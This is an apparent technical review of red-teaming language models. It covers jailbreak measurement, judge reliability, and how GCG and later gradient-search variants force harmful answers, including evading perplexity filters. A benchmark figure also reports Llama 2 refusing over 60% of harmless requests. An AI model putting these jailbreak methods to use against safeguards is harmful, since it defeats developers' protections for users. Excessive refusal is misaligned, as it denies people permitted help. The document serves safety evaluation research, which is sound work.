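# White-box and black-box red-teaming of generative models, and the cost of optimising each prompt by gradient

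## Red-teaming, levels of access and how success is counted

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave, in order to measure or fix the weakness. It began in the United States military's Cold War simulations in the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the adversary and a "blue team" defended. It later spread to computer security, airport security and machine learning, according to Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Much of it now targets generative models, which produce text or images in response to a written request called a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as one for a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the refused output anyway. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks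 from prompt injections by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user by planting text in something the model will read, such as a web page.

People red-team for two reasons, which call for different evidence. If a tester wants to find one failure, a single harmful answer is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes such work as a kind of "existence proof", useful for finding problems nobody had thought to look for. One jailbreak is of little use to a tester who wants to know how often, or how easily, the model fails, so that someone can decide whether the new version is safer than the old one. Verma and colleagues compare red-teaming to discovering software bugs and writing new test cases for them, and benchmark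 evaluation to running the existing tests again.

In practice, researchers have not clearly separated showing that an attack can succeed from measuring how often it does. Papers on jailbreaks routinely report a success rate, and readers use it to rank attacks and models. Chouldechova and colleagues think these rates often don't justify such rankings. Nasr and colleagues come closer to seeking an existence proof. They give the attacker large computing resources and test whether a defence holds at all, not how hard it is to break.

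### Who can see what

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) treats automated attack as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, some of which work. A method needs a way to propose candidates and a goal to guide the search. The goals it can use depend on how much of the model the tester can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the tester gets | Who usually has it |
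|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights, internal states and gradients | The developer; anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Grey-box | Scores for the possible next pieces of text, usually with the text itself | API customers, where the provider exposes scores |
| Black-box | The finished text or image only | Any API customer |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an API is the interface a customer's program uses to send requests to a company's model. Nasr and colleagues call grey-box access "blackbox (with logits)", and some papers call it black-box, so readers can't tell from the label alone what access an attack needed.

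A user of open weights can do everything to the downloaded model that its developer can. But the download doesn't include any filters and monitors that a company runs around its own service, so white-box access to a model doesn't give full knowledge of the product.

For closed models, grey-box access has become harder to get. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists an option to return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the model's scores) along with the reply. But a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the error returned for GPT-5 series models: reasoning models do not support the option. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. This layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves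 the field empty, so its users get only the generated output.

### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that is common in this literature, has 32,000. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Many layers of arithmetic then combine the embeddings with the model's weights to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula converts the logits into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. One run through the layers, from input to logits, is called a forward pass.

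A loss is a single number for how far the model's output is from some desired output. In training, the desired output is the text the model is learning to predict. An attacker can use the same device for another end, by choosing an output the model ought to refuse to give and asking how improbable the model finds it. If the desired output has m tokens, and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to pₘ, each in the context of the tokens before it, then

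loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ).

If two tokens each have probability 0.1, the loss is about 4.6. If a change to the prompt raises both probabilities to 0.5, the loss drops to about 1.4. The attack has made progress, even if the finished text is still a refusal. An attacker who sees only the finished text would miss that progress, which is a large part of why scores are useful.

The gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. A backward pass computes it by working through the layers in reverse and applying the chain rule at each one. This takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward pass and requires the weights and the intermediate results, so only a white-box tester can do it. The smallest Llama 2 represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token suffix added to a prompt consists of 81,920 numbers.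 Measuring their effects one at a time would take a forward pass for each number, whereas a single backward pass computes all the rates.

An attack on images consists almost entirely of one repeated step. A pixel's brightness is a number, so the attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The picture still looks the same to a person. Nasr and colleagues recall that algorithms of this sort, which need little compute, broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any human could.

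Text is made of discrete tokens, so it cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. A user cannot type a point halfway between the embeddings of two words. The gradient still indicates a direction in the embedding space, but the attacker has to move to an actual token, and the gradient is only reliable close to the starting point. The move can therefore easily raise the loss instead of lowering it. Trying every suffix is infeasible, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard white-box attack on language models, therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and checks them with forward passes. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Text-to-image models present the same difficulty, because their prompts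 are also text.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

A measurement starts with a set of behaviours, each a single harmful request. The attack turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the target (the model under test) answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, but it is usually a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a chat model with grading instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviours for which the attack obtained at least one harmful answer within its budget. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked. If an attack fails 99 times on a behaviour and succeeds once, that behaviour still counts as a success.

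*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), one of two behaviour sets in common use, contains 510 behaviours, 400 in text only and 110 with an image. The text behaviours include 100 requests for copyrighted material and another 100 that refer to an accompanying passage, which makes the latter harder to satisfy with a search engine. The benchmark reserves 410 behaviours for testing and forbids tuning on them. It also fixes the length of the target's answers at 512 tokens, because Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work. *HarmBench* calculates ASR as the share of test cases that succeed, which equals the share of behaviours only when each behaviour has one test case.

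*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offers a smaller set of 100 harmful behaviours. A little over half are new, and the rest come from older collections, including HarmBench. Its public leaderboard records whether an attack had white-box access, log-probabilities or only the finished text. The benchmark also pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch models that look safe because they refuse too much. With no added defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, another open-weight chat model.

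If the list of test requests is poor, the results based on it are unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests under "Political Activities" in a different published set, all of which were meant to violate OpenAI's usage policy, and found that only one clearly did. A model's answers to the other nine might not be failures.

### What attempts and judges do to the number

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to any request in the set once in a hundred tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, with p = 0.01. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use these figures to show that 90 tries turn a 1% rate into one of about 60%. Now add a judge that catches every harmful answer but also passes 2% of the harmless ones. The expected ASR becomes:

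| | Judge without errors | Judge that passes 2% of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt per behaviour | 1% | 3% |
| 90 attempts per behaviour | 60% | 93% |

The model is the same in all four cells. With 90 attempts and the faulty judge, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would score 84%. The table illustrates a mechanism and does not predict results for any real model, because real attempts are seldom independent and real requests differ in difficulty.

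Giving one attack more attempts than another has distorted published comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, which samples many answers under different generation settings, and reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for theirs on a version of Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that GCG was allowed one answer per behaviour and the other method 392. They then sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 fifty times each, at a setting that makes the output highly random, and obtained an attack success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The judges differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but an attack given fifty tries should at least succeed more often than the unaltered request sent fifty times.

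The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three small open models and translated the answers back. The ASR was 96.0% when they checked answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they used a judge model to score whether answers were specific and convincing. When they reviewed the 50 answers selected from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The study is small and nobody repeated its runs, but sampling luck is unlikely to explain much of a gap this large.

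Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave the same 596 answers, which people had already labelled, to four automated judges. People found about 45% of the answers harmful. The percentage each judge flagged can be calculated from its precision (the share of flagged answers that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the judge flags), both of which Gao reports. The classifier trained for the task flagged 53%, and three small chat models flagged 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the instructions to the chat models, so better wording might have brought their results closer to the human figure.

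Researchers disagree about how accurate the best judges are. Chao and colleagues tested six on 300 examples. Phrase matching agreed with the human majority 56% of the time and Llama 3 70B, an open chat model, did so 90.7% of the time, so they adopted Llama 3 70B. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the output of actual attacks and found several judges, though not Llama 3 70B, close to chance. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schwinn and colleagues sent human labellers only the answers that one automated judge had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the flagged answers are the ones an ASR counts. They suggest multiplying the rate by the judge's precision and collecting several flagged answers per behaviour before declaring success. In one of their comparisons,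 this correction moved an attack that relies on heavy resampling from first place to last.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two models each fail on half of all requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge undercounts one model's failures and overcounts the other's, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A developer comparing two versions of a model could mistake such a difference for an improvement.

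Even a valid attack success rate (ASR) describes only one configuration of one attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) varied the configuration of PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a black-box method in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. The best configuration failed on some requests where others succeeded. A defender who fixes only the failures found with the best configuration may leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

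A serious safety test therefore needs many behaviours, several attacks and settings, and repeated attempts, and the developer has to run it again for every new version. With so many runs, the computation each attack needs matters a great deal. GCG, which needs the model's weights, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps at its usual settings, or 256,000 for one behaviour. PAIR, which doesn't need the weights, averaged between 30 and 88 queries in tests by Chao and colleagues. What does access to a model's internals add to a test, and how much computation does it take, when a developer must test thousands of prompts on many versions of a model?

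## How gradient search builds an adversarial prompt

GCG adds a suffix, a short run of extra tokens, to the end of a user message that contains a harmful request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and used suffixes of 20 tokens. The search changes only the suffix, leaving the request, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's as they are.

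### Forcing the opening of the answer

The search needs a loss to reduce, and therefore a text for the model to produce. A complete harmful answer seems the obvious choice, but Zou and colleagues rejected it. Any request has many possible answers, and the model may give the attacker's version a tiny probability even when it would readily produce another. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many. They settled on the first few words of an answer, in which the model agrees and restates the request. If q is the request, s the suffix and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of the chosen opening, the loss is

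L(s) = −[log p(y₁ | q, s) + log p(y₂ | q, s, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | q, s, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)].

The bar means "given". Later papers call this objective token forcing. Each term is conditioned on the earlier tokens of the opening, whether or not the model would have produced them. The attacker can therefore compute all m terms of the loss in one forward pass over the request, suffix and opening, without generating an answer.

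A model forced to open its answer by agreeing tends to carry out the request, because it computes each token from all the text before it, including its own answer so far. Refusals usually come in the first few words. After an opening that agrees and names the task, the most likely continuation is usually the task itself. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode", which describes what they observed more than it explains it. Some models still agree in the first sentence and refuse in the second.

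The opening also has to be long enough to tie the answer to the request. If the attacker targeted only an agreeable first word, the search could settle on a suffix that makes the model ignore the question and tell a joke, giving a low loss but a harmless answer.

### One step of GCG

A one-hot vector records which token occupies a position. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 for Llama 2), with a 1 for the current token and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the model's embedding table gives that token's embedding, so the backward pass can continue past the embedding to the one-hot entries. The gradient there has one number for every token in the vocabulary, including those not currently in that position.

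Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, spell out what these numbers mean. Let a be the embedding of the current token and b that of a possible replacement. Then

predicted change in loss = ∇L(a) · (b − a),

where ∇L(a) is the gradient at the current embedding and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The formula assumes that the loss keeps the same slope all the way from one token to the other. One step of GCG, at the settings Zou and colleagues used, then goes as follows:

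1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current suffix. This gives a predicted change for each of 32,000 tokens at each of 20 positions, or 640,000 predictions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted decrease.
3. Create 512 candidate suffixes. Each one copies the current suffix and replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
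4. Run a forward pass on every candidate to get its actual loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix, and start again.

The shortlists allow 5,120 replacements, so a batch of 512 tests at most a tenth of them. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate in each batch and discards the rest, and a "coordinate" is one position in the suffix. The published algorithm doesn't compare that candidate with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

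The search uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, because every other token is too far from the current one for the gradient's predictions to be reliable. Xu and colleagues point to a further weakness in these predictions. They depend on a token's distance as well as its direction, so a distant token can outrank a closer one that is better aligned with the direction of lower loss. As Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Breadth Beats Depth*, "Gradient scores only propose replacements". The search then uses forward passes to choose among them.

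A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that a user asks a small model to suggest a pet, that the attacker wants the answer to begin "A parrot", and that the suffix has three tokens, currently "lamp spoon river". The model gives the wanted opening a probability of 5%, so the loss is 3.0. The backward pass produces a shortlist of two words for each position, and the attacker samples four of the six possible replacements:

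| Candidate suffix | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| **feather** spoon river | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| lamp **beak** river | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| lamp spoon **wing** | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| lamp **feather** river | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The candidate with the worst predicted effect raises the probability of the opening the most, to about 17%, while the one with the best predicted effect lowers it. The new suffix is therefore "lamp feather river". The gradient was still useful because it let the attacker use the four forward passes on words that had some chance of helping. The attacker must now recompute it, since putting "beak" in the first position may have a different effect with "feather" beside it.

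### From HotFlip to GCG

The idea of scoring token swaps with a gradient is older than chatbots. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to fool a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four categories. One forward and one backward pass estimated the effect of every possible character change, so HotFlip could choose changes without testing each one. Changing one letter of "mood" moved an article about Soweto from world news to science and technology. To combine several changes, HotFlip used a beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial solutions at each stage. On average it changed about 4% of the characters.

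*White-to-Black* (2019) criticised HotFlip because it learns nothing from one example that it could use on the next. This criticism applies equally to GCG when it starts afresh on each request.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the forward passes. Its purpose was to find out what language models had learned in training, not to attack them. It searched for "trigger" tokens that would draw out that knowledge, for instance by getting a model to fill in a blank after a film review with a positive or negative word. The method picks one trigger position, shortlists replacements by gradient, runs a forward pass for each, and keeps the best. The triggers it found were mostly nonsense to a human reader, but with them RoBERTa classified reviews with 91% accuracy without further training.

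GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in that it spreads each step's forward passes over the whole suffix instead of using them all on a single position. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same 512 candidates per step. When the goal was to make Llama 2 output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 57% of strings and AutoPrompt on 3%. The gap was much smaller when any real attempt at the harmful task counted as success, at 56% against 45% on Llama 2 and 99% against 95% on Vicuna. So the change matters most for hard targets, and AutoPrompt already worked against a weakly defended model.

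### Searching between the tokens

Another family of methods, called continuous relaxation, allows a position in the prompt to hold a mixture of tokens during the search. A mixture of 70% "feather" and 30% "beak", for example, has an embedding that is the weighted average of the two. Nobody can type such a mixture, but the model can process it, so an attacker can adjust the weights by ordinary gradient descent, as with the pixels of an image. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass, with no batch of candidates. At the end, the attacker has to turn the mixtures back into tokens and may lose most of the progress.

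*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, a gradient search for a probability distribution over prompts. The distribution is defined by a table of adjustable numbers, with a row for each position and a column for each token. To draw a sample from it, GBDA uses the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that adds random noise to the numbers and converts them into weights. A temperature setting controls how close each set of weights comes to a single token. Because the formula is smooth, a gradient can pass through it, which would be impossible if GBDA picked a token outright. The loss also includes a penalty for improbable text and another for drifting from the meaning of the original, as *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. When the search ends, the attacker samples real tokens from the distribution.

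*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps two versions of the prompt. The soft version consists of embeddings that can take any value, and the hard version replaces each of these with the nearest real token. At every step, PEZ computes the gradient at the hard prompt and uses it to update the soft one. Small changes add up until a different token becomes the nearest, and then the hard prompt changes too. The gradients therefore always come from text that somebody could type. PEZ has also been used outside red-teaming. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran it for 3,000 steps per image to find a text prompt that matched the image.

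Projected gradient descent works on the mixture weights directly. After a gradient step, the weights at a position may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so a projection moves them to the nearest valid set. A second projection limits their entropy, a measure of how widely the weight is spread, which pushes each mixture towards a single token. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) increases this pressure gradually at the start, lets the search insert or remove tokens, and returns to the best solution so far if progress stalls. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the same procedure and describes how to turn the mixtures back into text. The attacker takes the token with the largest weight at each position, converts these tokens to characters, and splits the characters into tokens again. The last step is needed because users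 send characters, and the model's software may split them into different tokens from those the search chose.

In Zou and colleagues' tests, two older relaxation methods, GBDA and PEZ, succeeded on 4% and 11% of behaviours respectively with Vicuna, and on none with Llama 2. However, the comparison with GCG was unequal, because each had only about a tenth of GCG's computation, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. GBDA and PEZ each ran 16 prompts in parallel for 500 steps, which makes 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes, while GCG made 256,000 forward passes.

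### Replacing the target text with a classifier

The attacks on chat models described so far need someone to choose the words that the model should produce. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) presents a method, Gradient-Based Red Teaming (GBRT), that doesn't require these words. Its loss is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is safe, and the search changes the prompt to minimise this estimate.

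GBRT has to carry a gradient through the whole process of generating an answer. The prompt starts as a set of token weights, from which the Gumbel-softmax draws a mixture of tokens. For each token of the model's answer, GBRT again passes on a mixture instead of picking one token. The classifier then scores the mixed answer. The backward pass runs from that score through the classifier and every step of the model's generation to the prompt's token weights, and GBRT updates only those weights. At the end, the attacker takes the token with the largest weight at each position.

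Wichers and colleagues tested this on a version of Google's LaMDA with 2 billion parameters, which served as both target and classifier. During the search, prompts were six tokens long and answers were four. They collected 200 prompts with each version of the method and used a separate, larger classifier to evaluate longer answers. For the basic version, the classifier used in the search counted 71% of prompts as successes. The separate classifier counted 33% when given both prompt and answer, and 12% when given the answer alone. In many cases, the search had found an offensive prompt that triggered the classifier even though the answer was harmless.

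Hiding the prompt from the classifier during the search raised the last figure to 57%. A penalty for unnatural prompts raised it to 62%. By the same measure, a rival method that trains a language model to write prompts by reinforcement learning reached 12%, and prompts written by people reached 4%. Wichers and colleagues ran 500 to 1,000 tuning trials for each version of their own method but tried only 40 combinations of settings for the rival, so some of the gap may come from tuning. GBRT looks for any prompt that leads to an unsafe answer, so it can find failures that nobody had listed. But without a list of behaviours to test, it doesn't produce an attack success rate in the usual sense.

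### What later versions of GCG change

Most of the later work keeps GCG's basic step and tries to reduce the number of steps needed. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) does this by smoothing the gradient. Its method, MAC, keeps a running average of the gradients from earlier steps and uses it to draw up the shortlists. This has almost no benefit when MAC attacks one request at a time. On Vicuna, at the paper's preferred setting, the success rate rose from 75% to 76% and the average number of steps fell from 12.62 to 12.55, which are smaller differences than the variation between runs. Momentum helped more when Zhang and Wei optimised one suffix for 20 requests together. The average success rate then rose from 38% to 49%, though with a wide spread. That makes sense, since the gradient changes from request to request and there is more to smooth out.

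Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, made three changes to GCG and called the result I-GCG. They wrote a longer target opening. They also let a step change several tokens: after the usual forward passes, I-GCG takes the seven best single replacements, merges them one after another into the suffix, tests each merged version and keeps the best. Finally, they solved one easy request first and used its suffix as the starting point for all the others. They tested the changes on Llama 2 with 50 requests from AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG:

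| Version | ASR | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| With the longer opening only | 82% | 955 |
| With several tokens per step only | 72% | 418 |
| With the borrowed starting suffix only | 68% | 64 |
| With all three | 100% | 55 |

Starting from a suffix found in an earlier search accounts for nearly all of the saving in steps, though it departs slightly from optimising each prompt separately. The average of 55 steps excludes the work of finding that first suffix. This omission matters little over hundreds of requests but a lot over a few.

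TAO-Attack, which Xu and colleagues published in March 2026, changes both the loss and the choice of tokens. Until the model produces the target opening, the loss rewards that opening and penalises typical refusals after it. Once the opening appears, the loss penalises the harmless continuation the model has just given, which pushes the search towards other continuations. To shortlist tokens, TAO-Attack first picks those that best match the direction of lower loss, and only then considers distance.

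To compare TAO-Attack fairly with I-GCG, Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same fixed starting suffix and up to 1,000 steps. On Mistral-7B, an open model, TAO-Attack needed 86 steps on average and had a success rate of 100%, while I-GCG needed 406 and had a success rate of 80%. On Llama 2 the averages were 305 and 604 steps. TAO-Attack's steps are slower, taking 6.1 to 7.1 seconds against 5.7, so if those timings apply to Mistral-7B, TAO-Attack was about four times as fast there. Most of the improvement seems to come from the change to the loss. When Xu and colleagues added their changes one by one, the new way of choosing tokens raised the success rate from 55% to 65%, and replacing I-GCG's longer opening with the penalty on refusals raised it to 100%. They conclude that I-GCG's kind of opening isn't effective, which is hard to reconcile with the jump from 54% to 82% that Jia and colleagues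 reported for it. The two teams used different automated judges, and may also have allowed searches of different lengths.

Breadth-Oriented Suffix Search (BOSS), which Xiao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, keeps GCG's optimisation step but divides the steps among several searches. GCG refines a single suffix for 500 steps, and the best suffix at step 30 may not lead to the best one at step 500. BOSS runs ten searches of 30 steps each, then chooses four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 more steps, for the same total of 500. It chooses them partly by the loss on the requests that remain hardest, because the average loss can keep improving through requests on which the attack already succeeds.

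On Llama 2, this raised GCG's success rate from 44% to 79% and cut the search time from 471 minutes to 195. Both versions take 500 steps, so the time saved doesn't come from running fewer steps. The search produces one suffix for 20 training requests, so these times aren't comparable with the time GCG takes on a single prompt.

### Unreadable suffixes and perplexity filters

GCG does not optimise for readability, so its suffixes usually look like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. A defender can detect them with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. Ordinary prose has much lower perplexity than random tokens, so a filter can reject any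 prompt above some threshold before the model answers it.

Zhang and Wei tested such a filter, taken from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), on suffixes optimised for many requests at once. The filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 73% to 28%, but MAC's only from 86% to 76%. They hadn't designed MAC to produce more natural text, and they call this "an unexpected benefit". Each figure comes from a few shared suffixes, so the results may be partly due to chance.

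An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can include perplexity in the loss. When Thompson and Sklar (2024) did this in *FLRT*, the search lowered perplexity by repeating the same token dozens of times, since repetition is easy to predict, or by finding nonsense that one particular model happened to rate as likely. They therefore averaged the perplexity over several models and added a penalty for repetition. With these changes and a stronger search, they succeeded on more than 93% of AdvBench requests with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna while keeping perplexity below 33. A perplexity filter, though a good defence against plain GCG, is therefore a poor one against an attacker who has planned for it.

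### Sensitivity to settings

The choice of target opening can make a search easy or nearly hopeless. Thompson and Sklar compared two ordinary first words for an answer to the same harmful request. Llama 3 assigned one a probability of about 4 in a million and the other about 8 in a thousand trillion. The loss therefore starts about 20 points higher for the second word, even though the choice between them makes no difference to a reader. The starting suffix also matters. Jia and colleagues started from rows of different punctuation marks and found that the loss fell at different speeds, with no way to tell in advance which mark would be best.

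These effects make a failed attack hard to interpret. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 150 steps on 50 HarmBench behaviours and succeeded on 44% with Llama 2 and 28% with Llama 3. Llama 3 may be safer, but it may also give the standard opening a lower probability before the search starts, in which case a different opening or a longer search could eliminate the difference.

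### Low loss without a harmful answer

The loss covers only the opening of the response, so an attack can do very well on it and still fail. Thompson and Sklar found that Llama 2 and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, often produced the forced opening and then went back to refusing, even with a loss near zero. One cause was that the search kept finding suffixes that contained part of the target opening, which the model repeated without going on to do the task. Xu and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which the model announces a dangerous program and then writes a safe one. Conversely, Xiao and colleagues note that the loss can stay well above zero on a request where the attack already succeeds.

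On average, attacks that reach a lower loss succeed more often. Najmuldeen and Mousavi also attacked versions of Llama 3 that stop computing partway through the model's 32 layers. With 15 layers, the final loss was three times that of the full model, and GCG succeeded on 4% of HarmBench behaviours instead of 28%. But the shortened model was also worse at ordinary tasks, so it may simply have been less able to give a harmful answer.

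Thompson and Sklar's remedy was to have the search imitate a copy of the target model, which they had trained on 2,500 harmful answers until it no longer refused. The copy writes the start of an answer to each request, and the search forces only the first few tokens of that answer. For the rest, it looks for a prompt that makes the original model's token probabilities, or its internal states at one layer, match those of the copy. Because the copy is so similar to the target, its text is more likely to be something the target would write, and the loss now covers part of the answer beyond the opening. However, the tester has to be able to retrain the model as well as compute its gradients.

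## What per-prompt optimisation costs, from one prompt to a full safety test

Researchers who improve GCG usually report their savings in steps or minutes. But a step takes more computation in some methods than in others, and running time depends on the graphics processor (GPU) and the software, so a tester can't apply either figure directly to a different model or laboratory. The floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, is a more stable unit. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses FLOPs to compare different attacks on one scale, because the choice of GPU and batching can change the running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder.

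### Counting the operations in one search

When a typical language model processes a token, it uses nearly every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. With N weights and a text of L tokens,

cost of a forward pass ≈ 2NL FLOPs.

This leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which is small for texts of about a hundred tokens.

Each step of GCG needs a gradient, which costs as much as three forward passes because the backward pass counts as two, and one more forward pass for each of B candidate suffixes. For a search of T steps,

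cost of one search ≈ T × (B + 3) × 2NL FLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the gradient as three forward passes, but they assign two to the backward pass and one to GCG's work on the whole vocabulary. Changing the total to two or four changed the compute for a step with 128 candidates by only about 1% on large models.

Take a model with 8 billion weights, and let the request, suffix and target opening come to 100 tokens. GCG's usual settings are 512 candidates and 500 steps, which gives:

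| | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100 = 1.6 × 10¹² |
| One step | 515 × 1.6 × 10¹² ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| One search | 500 × 8.2 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The gradient accounts for only 0.6% of the total computation, although it is the part that requires white-box access. Nearly all the computation goes into measuring the candidates' loss, and an attacker who proposed candidates another way would have to measure their loss too.

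Judging adds little compute if the tester does it only at the end of the search. The judge that Ehghaghi and colleagues used has 8 billion weights and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer, so one verdict takes as much compute as testing 20 candidates. This is noticeable if the judge runs at every step, but a single verdict at the end is negligible compared with the 256,000 candidates tested in a full search.

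Two published figures support this estimate. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used GCG to recover the prompt behind a given output, with up to 700 steps of 700 candidates. It put the total at about 490,700 forward passes, one for each candidate and one more per step. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, an open-source framework for running text searches of this kind, limited each run to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which they describe as roughly one original GCG run on the models they tested. For a model with 8 billion weights, that limit corresponds to a text of 73 tokens instead of 100, so it is close to the estimate above.

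### A test campaign, calculated and measured

Suppose a developer wants to measure the attack success rate on 200 behaviours. Because the search involves chance, the developer runs it three times per behaviour with different random seeds, and runs the whole test on five versions of the model. That makes 3,000 searches and about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, about 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU, would finish one search in 17 minutes and all 3,000 in about 860 hours, or 36 days.

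Measured times per prompt range from a little less than this to almost nine times as much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports 1.8 hours and 72 GB of GPU memory for GCG at its default settings on an A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. That measurement dates back to at least 2023, when it appeared in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues), which introduced PAIR and reported a time of 34 seconds for it.

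In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) report using much less compute. They ran GCG separately on each of 100 prompts for three open models, which took 18 A100-hours for Gemma-7B, 24 for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 for Qwen3-8B. The total was 64 hours, or about 13 minutes per prompt per model. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own implementation of GCG with the widely used nanoGCG, using identical settings on the same GPU. Theirs took about 60 minutes per search, and nanoGCG took about 149.

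| | Weights in the target | GPU | Time per search | GPU-hours for 3,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotsinski and Eustratiadis | 7 to 8 billion | A100 | 13 minutes | 640 |
| Calculation | 8 billion | Assumed speed | 17 minutes | 860 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, own program | 12 billion | RTX A6000 | 60 minutes | 3,000 |
| Robey | Probably 13 billion | A100 | 108 minutes | 5,400 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, nanoGCG | 12 billion | RTX A6000 | 149 minutes | 7,450 |

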